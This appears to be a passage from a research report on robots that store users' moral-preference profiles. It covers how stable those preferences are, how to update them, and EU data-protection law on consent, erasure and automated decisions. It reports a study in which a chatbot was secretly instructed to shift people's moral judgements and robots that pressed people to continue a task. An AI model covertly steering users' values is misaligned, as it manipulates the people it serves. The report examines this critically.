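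*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* comes closest to testing whether a stored grade would last. Frail older people rated the importance of six aims three times over 24 weeks. At least 80 per cent of participants gave stable ratings for five of the aims, including comfort and independence, but only 61 per cent did for extending life. Some grades in a profile might likewise become outdated within months, while others last for years. In a larger American sample, *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that 700 of 5,646 older adults, about 12 per cent, changed their preference about limiting treatment within eight years.

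People can also forget what an instruction means even though the instruction hasn't changed. *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect on Code Status* reports on hospital patients who had decided whether they wanted resuscitation. Several years later, they knew notably less about resuscitation and its likely results. The researchers recommend repeated conversations. Similarly, a user who graded "people in an emergency" years ago may need a reminder of what the robot counts as an emergency.

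### Ways to keep a profile current

Asking again is the simplest remedy for wavering. If a user gives her usual answer 85 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers on separate days will match it about 94 per cent of the time. For six hard questions, the chance of matching all her usual answers rises from 38 to 69 per cent. But repeated questions take time, and people lose patience. Keswani and colleagues paid participants 12 dollars an hour, yet only 132 of the 1,410 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks. Using the majority also delays the response to a real change of mind, because two old answers outnumber a new one. Boerstler and colleagues think one session may be enough for questions with a clear answer, so a designer could repeat only the hard ones.

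Keswani and colleagues recommend asking for reasons, since choices alone cannot show why someone changed their answer. But people can give reasons for views they do not hold. Many of Hall and colleagues' participants argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers. In Keswani and colleagues' own study, participants' descriptions of what mattered to them did not always match their choices. Those with the most stable answers used only a few details about the patients but tended to say that more were important. Reasons also reveal more about a user than grades do, as Exosoul's prose profiles showed.

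A conversation about reasons can even change the views it is meant to record. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people discuss misconduct, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings of immorality fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed after conversations with a neutral chatbot, which participants found just as convincing as the persuasive one.

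The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for their results. They did not test a chatbot that asks about moral views without trying to change them. A robot that only asks and listens could be harmless in this respect, but its user might not notice if the manufacturer had instructed it to do otherwise.

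Some methods give recent answers more weight, which helps when views really change but also gives a passing mood more influence. Suppose Alice gives elderly people a 4 on three occasions and then, after an irritating journey, a 1. The plain average is 3.25. If each answer counts twice as much as the one before, the average drops to 2.4, and elderly people fall below injured people, to whom she gives a 3. But if she has truly changed her mind, 2.4 is still too high.

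An expiry date would force a user to review her profile periodically, and might help a company meet its legal duty to keep personal data accurate. It would not solve the problem of answers that vary from day to day, and the kidney studies give no basis for choosing a date. The ratings of frail patients suggest that a single date for the whole profile would be too late for some entries and needlessly early for others. Deleting an entry before the user has replaced it could also be dangerous. RobEthiChor treats a missing grade as a zero, so if a woman had always put injured people first and that entry was deleted, her robot would ignore injuries.

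Whether confirming before acting is the safest choice depends on how the robot asks. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, a window after each choice showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let the participant go back. People went back less than 2 per cent of the time, even on the hard pairs, where 12 to 14 per cent of their answers differed from their usual ones. An immediate check like this catches accidental choices but not doubtful judgements. A robot at a lift would be asking months after the user filled in her profile, which is closer to asking the question afresh. It should probably ask without showing her the stored answer, because Hall and colleagues' participants readily defended answers that were not theirs.

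Asking the user to confirm every decision would defeat the purpose of a stored profile. A robot like RobEthiChor could instead act on the profile when the margin between two claims is wide and ask the user when it is only a point or two. This would limit the interruptions to cases where an unstable grade could change the result. It wouldn't detect a complete change in a user's views, since her old grades might still produce a wide margin.

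### Preferences as changing requirements

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that ethical preferences should be requirements that a system keeps revising while it runs, within the limits of hard ethics. Engineers normally settle requirements before they build a system. Under this proposal, designers would instead leave "empty slots" for the preferences and specify how the system collects, updates and enforces them. The paper sets out a research agenda, not a working solution.

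Its example is a drone that monitors the environment and has to balance collecting good data against disturbing wildlife and invading the privacy of people nearby. The acceptable amount of disturbance may depend on the season, even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, a person can believe all year that birds should be left alone while they are nesting. A profile divided by context can already handle such cases. A change in the person's values requires a different kind of update, and a system that confuses the two could overwrite a lasting preference because of a temporary circumstance.

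The kidney studies suggest that a rule for updating might, for instance, require several contrary answers on different days before changing a grade, and treat a close decision as a tie until the user's answers become consistent. Autili and colleagues ask how a system can learn from feedback without exposing itself to manipulation, and Teng and colleagues' results make that question more pressing. Autili and colleagues also want systems to record the preferences and circumstances behind each adaptation. Alice could then find out when her grade for elderly people fell and whether one bad journey was responsible.

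## Consent to a stored moral profile under European data protection law

Anyone who stores Alice's grades, or a log of how they have changed, holds personal data about her. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed such data since 2018. It places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. At an airport, the controller would probably be the company behind the app, the airport that runs the robots, or both.

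If Alice from RobEthiChor's tests were a real passenger in Europe, the app would keep her grades for years and receive her current status, such as "pregnant" and "injured", before each trip.

### Which parts of the profile are sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to a fixed list of special categories of data, including health data and data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs. A company may use such data only under one of a few exceptions. For an airport robot, the obvious exception is the user's explicit consent.

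Alice's pregnancy status is health data. In 2003 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a Swedish parish volunteer had published health data when she wrote on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Information that someone is pregnant also fits the GDPR's definition, since it reveals something about that person's physical condition.

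A record may count as special category data even if it doesn't explicitly state anything sensitive. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* reports that a Norwegian appeal court upheld a fine against the dating app Grindr in 2025 and confirmed that the fact that someone uses the app is special category data. By the same reasoning, a log showing that Alice travelled with an assistance robot might reveal something about her health.

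The grades are a harder case. The main argument for treating them as philosophical beliefs rests on the Court's 2022 ruling in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an official website published parts of the declarations, including the names of partners. The Court held that a partner's name is special category data if readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. Data can therefore reveal a belief without stating it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that it does not matter whether the inference is correct or whether the company intended it. An operator of moral profiles could hardly call the inference accidental, because it asks for the grades to learn what users think is right.

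However, a philosophical belief usually means more than an opinion. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that applies a different treaty, held in 1982 that a protected conviction needs a certain level of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A grade of 2 for people travelling with pets falls well short of that. Grades are also more ambiguous than a partner's name, which points to one conclusion. A high grade for elderly people could come from a Catholic, a Confucian or someone who is fond of her grandfather. About half the ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of moral dilemmas changed within a week, which one would not expect of settled convictions.

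No court appears to have ruled on stored moral preferences. A prose profile that records a person's reasons, like those in De Ninno and colleagues' experiment, would probably reveal a philosophical belief, but a short list of airport grades probably would not by itself.

The answer determines whether a company needs Alice's consent to store the grades. Ordinary personal data can be processed on other legal grounds, including the company's "legitimate interests". European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that a company using this ground must define its interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that the person's rights do not override it. If the grades are ordinary data and the company passes this test, it could store them without Alice's agreement. It would still need explicit consent to store her status. The Court also held in the *Meta* case that when a company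 collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rules apply to all of it. A cautious designer would therefore ask for explicit consent to store both.

### Consent, purpose and withdrawal

Explicit consent requires an express statement, such as ticking a box beside a sentence that names the data and its purpose. Scanning the robot to start a trip is not enough, because Alice could do that without thinking about her health. The company must also be able to prove that she consented, so the robot should not load a profile until the app sends a record of what she agreed to and when.

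The passenger must also be free to refuse consent. EU law has entitled passengers with reduced mobility to free assistance at airports since 2008, so an airport could not make that assistance depend on a moral profile. Its robots would need to carry passengers without profiles and apply the fallback rule when two such passengers want the same lift.

Partial refusal is harder to reconcile with free consent. In RobEthiChor's hospital test, Alice would lose her place to Bob if she withheld her pregnancy and prenatal care, but the fallback rule might put her first if her robot stayed out of the negotiation. A user who protects some of her privacy can therefore do worse than one who shares nothing. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without detriment, so the app should let users leave the negotiation altogether as well as hide single conditions.

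Consent covers only the purposes the company has named. If Alice agreed to let robots settle who takes a lift, the company may not use her grades to choose advertisements. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* describes focus groups whose participants feared that data from elderly care centres could reach insurance companies. A robot could reduce this risk by storing each entry with its permitted purpose and rejecting requests for any other purpose. Training software on users' profiles is a separate purpose and needs a separate request for consent. So does use by another organisation, such as a hospital that wants to read the profile Alice made for the airport.

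Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Alice consented with a tap in the app, the company can't require her to send a letter to withdraw. She may also change her mind halfway to the gate with her phone in her bag, so the robot needs a button or a spoken command for withdrawing consent. It would then unload her grades and status, switch to the fallback rule and still take her to the gate. Earlier negotiations remain lawful, since withdrawal applies only to the future.

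### Accuracy and correction

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If Alice gave injured people a 3 last year and would now give them a 5, the 3 is a correct record of her answer but no longer matches her view. In a 2017 case about an Irish trainee accountant who had asked to see his marked exam paper, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the data were collected. A wrong exam answer is still accurate data, because the paper is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time. Alice's grade is meant to show what she thinks now, so the old 3 is inaccurate.

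The robot would need to store the date of every grade and ask again from time to time. This works for lasting changes of mind. But a user who gives a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday may have no settled view for the record to match, so it is less clear what accuracy means for her. Storing a range, or marking the grade as uncertain, would describe her better than either number.

Users can also demand corrections. According to European Law Blog, the Court has required authorities to correct inaccurate gender data about a transgender refugee. The authority could ask for relevant evidence, but not for proof of surgery. The only evidence of a moral preference is the person's word, so the company should accept Alice's correction as soon as she makes it. A dishonest user could exploit this by raising the grade for his own condition on the way to the lift. A designer could prevent that by applying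 changes only after the current trip, and the delay would probably be lawful.

Grades that the software inferred are more likely to need correcting than those Alice entered, and she can't correct them unless she can see them. The app should show them beside the ones she entered, with the behaviour that produced them. After she corrects a grade, the software should stop inferring the old one from the same evidence, or the error will soon return.

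### Erasure and moving the profile elsewhere

When Alice withdraws consent, she can also require the company to erase her data, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes a pending case that bears on how thorough erasure may have to be. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register, and the diocese crossed out his details but left them readable. In October 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took the view that if he is entitled to erasure, the Church must obscure the details that identify him. Her opinion does not bind the Court, and the Church may still show compelling reasons to keep the entry.

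The Church can argue for keeping a baptismal register because it records a past event, an argument that a robot company lacks. If the Court follows her, marking a grade "inactive" would not count as erasing it. The company would have to delete the grade from the app, its servers and eventually its backups. Deleting it from the robot after each mission removes only one copy. Alice's grades are harder to delete from software trained on her answers, because they may no longer exist there as separate entries.

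The right to portability lets Alice take her data to another company in a structured, machine-readable format. It covers data she provided, if the company relied on consent or a contract. Regulators interpret this to include data observed while she used the service, but not conclusions drawn from that data. Alice could therefore take the grades she typed in but not the ones software deduced. Since robot makers share no format for moral profiles, the next robot may not be able to read her file. The GDPR encourages compatible formats but does not require the next company to accept one.

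### When the robot decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions, according to European Law Blog, are necessity for a contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent. Missing the last flight of the day or losing a hospital robot on the way to an urgent test might be a significant effect, but waiting a minute for the next lift is not.

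A robot that relied on consent for such decisions would have to offer human review. RobEthiChor can hand a decision back to its users, but Alice and Bob have no authority over each other. The airport would need a staff member who could overrule the robots within a minute or two, because a review after the plane has left would do little to help Bob.

Bob may also ask why he lost. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that software actually applied to them. A full answer would reveal Alice's pregnancy. The robot could instead report that, by Bob's own hospital grades, her claim scored 14 and his scored 13. If he wanted the details, under the Court's ruling the company would have to give them to a regulator or a judge, who would weigh his interest against her privacy.

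### Bystanders and the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to what a private person does purely for personal or household purposes. If Alice keeps her profile on her own phone and uses it only to reflect on her values, she has no duties under the regulation. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the app, or the airport once she sends the profile to its robot.

The household exemption also has limits for private owners. In 2014 the Court held that a Czech man's use of a home security camera that filmed part of the street and the house opposite was not a purely household activity. A robot that stays in the kitchen probably falls within the exemption, but one that accompanies its owner to the shops and films passers-by may not.

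Andriella and colleagues point out that a household robot adapted to one person may also collect data about relatives and guests. Because the robot moves, people find it harder to predict what it can see than with a fixed camera. It can also start conversations that draw information out of them. HRI Value Compass raises the possibility of a domestic abuser misusing a robot's data. The household exemption could then leave the victim without a GDPR claim against the abuser, though criminal law may still help.

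Andriella and colleagues note that bystanders, too, may infer a user's health from how a robot treats her, without seeing any data. An elderly man who watches Alice's robot take the lift ahead of him might guess that she has a medical condition, since he would otherwise have expected to go first.

The traveller on crutches, who has no robot or profile, presents the opposite difficulty. A robot would have to recognise his injury to take it into account. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, advises that footage of someone in a wheelchair becomes special category data if a system uses it to deduce facts about health, but is not such data in itself. A robot that looked for crutches so that it could give way would be making such a deduction, and the traveller has not consented to it.

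The robot could ask him whether he needs the lift first, which would let him decide what to disclose. It could also give way to anyone on foot without working out why they might need priority. The second method uses less data, but Alice would sometimes lose her place to a healthy man with a suitcase.

### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. None of the GDPR changes had become law by early December 2026. Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their negotiating position. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reported on 24 November that it had not yet done so. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000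 amendments proposed in Parliament. With so many proposed, the final text may differ considerably from both the Commission's and the Council's versions. Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that heads of government wanted agreement by the end of the year, which now looks very unlikely.

White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describe what the governments changed. Four of the proposals could affect Alice's profile.

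| | Commission's proposal | Governments' position | Possible effect on Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "personal data" | Data could fall outside the GDPR for a company that can't identify the person | Keep the definition, but clarify when coded data is personal | A firm that receives only coded negotiation records might not owe her any GDPR duties |
| Sensitive data in AI systems | It could stay if removal took disproportionate effort | Allow this with extra safeguards | A company might argue that her health data is too hard to remove from a trained model |
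| AI and legitimate interests | A new article would name AI development and operation | Clarify the legal ground and require safeguards | Storing her grades without consent might become easier, if they are not special category data |
| Requests to see one's own data | Companies could refuse some requests made for other purposes | Companies could refuse if they prove an abusive intention | She could probably still use a request to support a complaint |

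European Law Blog reports that governments reduced the draft's clause on legitimate interests to an explanatory recital in May and restored it as an article in September. The three-part test would formally stay the same, but the blog argues that lawmakers would decide in advance part of what each company now has to prove. This worry seems fair for moral profiles, because it is far from obvious that a company's interest in smoother queues outweighs a user's interest in keeping her values to herself.

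Access requests matter because users often cannot challenge a decision until they have seen the data behind it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who applied the Commission's proposals to four past disputes. In one, Uber drivers used their access rights to find out how software affected their work. The researchers concluded that the proposals would make it harder for similar drivers to succeed. The governments' version is narrower, since Lewis Silkin's example of abuse is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company.

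The Commission also wanted to reword Article 22. The published summaries of the governments' position do not mention this change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) had already welcomed the removal from an early draft of several proposals it considered dangerous. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that governments would simplify companies' duty to inform people in some low-risk situations. A file that records both a person's moral views and her pregnancy should not qualify as low risk.

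A separate AI law, in force since July 2026, has already widened the circumstances in which companies may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. An airport might rely on it to check whether its robots disadvantage pregnant passengers.

### Can consent to a robot be informed?

A company could formally meet all these duties and still obtain consent that means very little. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that telling people about a social robot does not ensure that they can decide freely about it. They draw mainly on Canadian law, where informed consent requires people to understand information as well as receive it.

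The argument starts with how people respond to social robots. A robot that smiles or holds someone's gaze triggers responses that people evolved for dealing with living things. People have these responses even when they know it is a machine, just as film audiences become attached to characters they know are fictional. A physical robot tends to have a stronger effect than a character on a screen. People may also trust a robot's advice because it comes from a computer, and feel rude ignoring it because the robot behaves like a person.

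Berzuk and colleagues cite several experiments. In one, participants did a dull task after hearing that they could quit at any time. When they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed, including some who believed the robot was broken or mistaken. In another, a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer. Other people have followed a robot the wrong way during an evacuation exercise and poured orange juice over a plant at a robot's request.

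These results show that robots can influence people, but they only partly support the claim that knowing about this influence doesn't protect people from it. The participants in the dull task knew they could leave, but they had not heard how the robot would try to keep them. None of the results cited compares people who knew about the technique with people who didn't. Human experimenters have obtained similar obedience, so a nurse might influence a patient's consent just as much. The evidence supports the conclusion that an information sheet is insufficient, but not that informed consent to a robot is impossible.

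Berzuk and colleagues propose that designers narrow the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and avoid building robots that compromise people's decision about whether to deal with them. They accept that neither goal is fully achievable, because a social robot's appeal depends partly on seeming more alive than it is.

For Alice's profile, the first goal would rule out a robot that turns its face away while a hidden camera keeps recording, or one that thanks her warmly for "sharing her values" as if it understood them. The second goal suggests asking for consent on her phone before she meets the robot. If the robot has to ask in person, it should use a flat tone, show equally prominent buttons for yes and no, and not look sad when she refuses. The small wheeled robots in RobEthiChor's tests have no faces, so the problem is milder for them than it would be for a companion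 robot.

Andriella and colleagues point out that people typically consent to the collection of data such as video, audio and activity logs without knowing what software will infer from it. This problem would exist even if robots had no social influence. Researchers sometimes conceal the inferences so that participants don't change their behaviour. Andriella and colleagues think the problem is probably worse in commercial products, which have no ethics committee. Alice may agree to let a robot record when she gives way, but not realise that a few months of such records could reveal her grades. The consent request should therefore list the conclusions the company intends to draw, with an example of each.

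### A choice of agreements

Users rarely get to negotiate how a robot uses and stores their data. Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, invited nine adults in Gothenburg to design a talking robot and the terms on which they would use it, over three sessions in two weeks. All nine worried about how a company would use and store their data, but six still wanted the robot to collect data so that it could adapt to them. Participants generally thought the data should be stored locally, where neither third parties nor the robot's manufacturer could access it.

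Two participants in a Swedish study suggested letting users choose between different agreements, but worried that companies might offer a cheaper agreement to people who gave up their data, and that some would accept without understanding the terms. Two people are too few to show how common this worry is, but regulators share it. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that large online platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if users can only choose between paying and accepting targeted advertising.

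For a robot, the choice might be between keeping the profile on the user's phone and storing it on the company's servers. A price difference that reflected the cost of storage would be reasonable. A large discount for using the company's servers would put the most pressure on people with little money, who might include many of those who need an assistance robot. The company would then hold the moral profiles of poorer customers, while richer ones kept theirs private.

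### Asking once or asking again

The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, although the European Data Protection Board recommends renewing it at suitable intervals. Medical researchers have gone further with "dynamic consent", which Kaye and colleagues described in 2015, because people who contribute tissue samples and health records to research collections cannot know what studies scientists will propose in ten years. Participants use a website or app to see what researchers are doing with their data, choose which kinds of study to support and change their minds later.

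Moral profiles have a similar problem. When Alice grades injured people at home, she can't foresee every lift, corridor and charging station where a robot will use her grade. Dynamic consent would let her approve airport use now and decide about hospitals when she first goes to one. She could also see how often her robot had given way, and why, before renewing her consent.

People probably would not read the requests. In an experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch published in 2018, 543 students signed up for an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

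Repetition seems to make this worse. Vance and colleagues (2018) showed people privacy warnings on their phones over three weeks, and people heeded the warnings less over time. The decline was much slower for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance. This suggests that people would soon say yes automatically to a robot that asked the same question at every lift, and that varying the design would help only somewhat.

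Volunteers in medical research also have more time and motivation than a passenger hurrying to a gate. A robot should therefore ask about consent rarely, and only after a change such as a new purpose, a new organisation or a new kind of inference. Between those occasions, Alice would probably learn more from a short account of one real decision than from a policy. Her robot might explain that it gave way to an elderly man on Tuesday because of her grades, and ask whether she wants it to keep doing that.

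An assistant like the one Exosoul envisages could also answer robots' requests on her behalf, using her stored preferences. The Commission proposed something similar for cookies, with browsers passing on each user's choices, but Lewis Silkin reports that governments removed the plan from their version. The assistant would spare her the interruptions, but the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and it would be hard for her to meet either condition if she never saw the request. The assistant could more safely handle refusals, which do not have to be informed to be valid.
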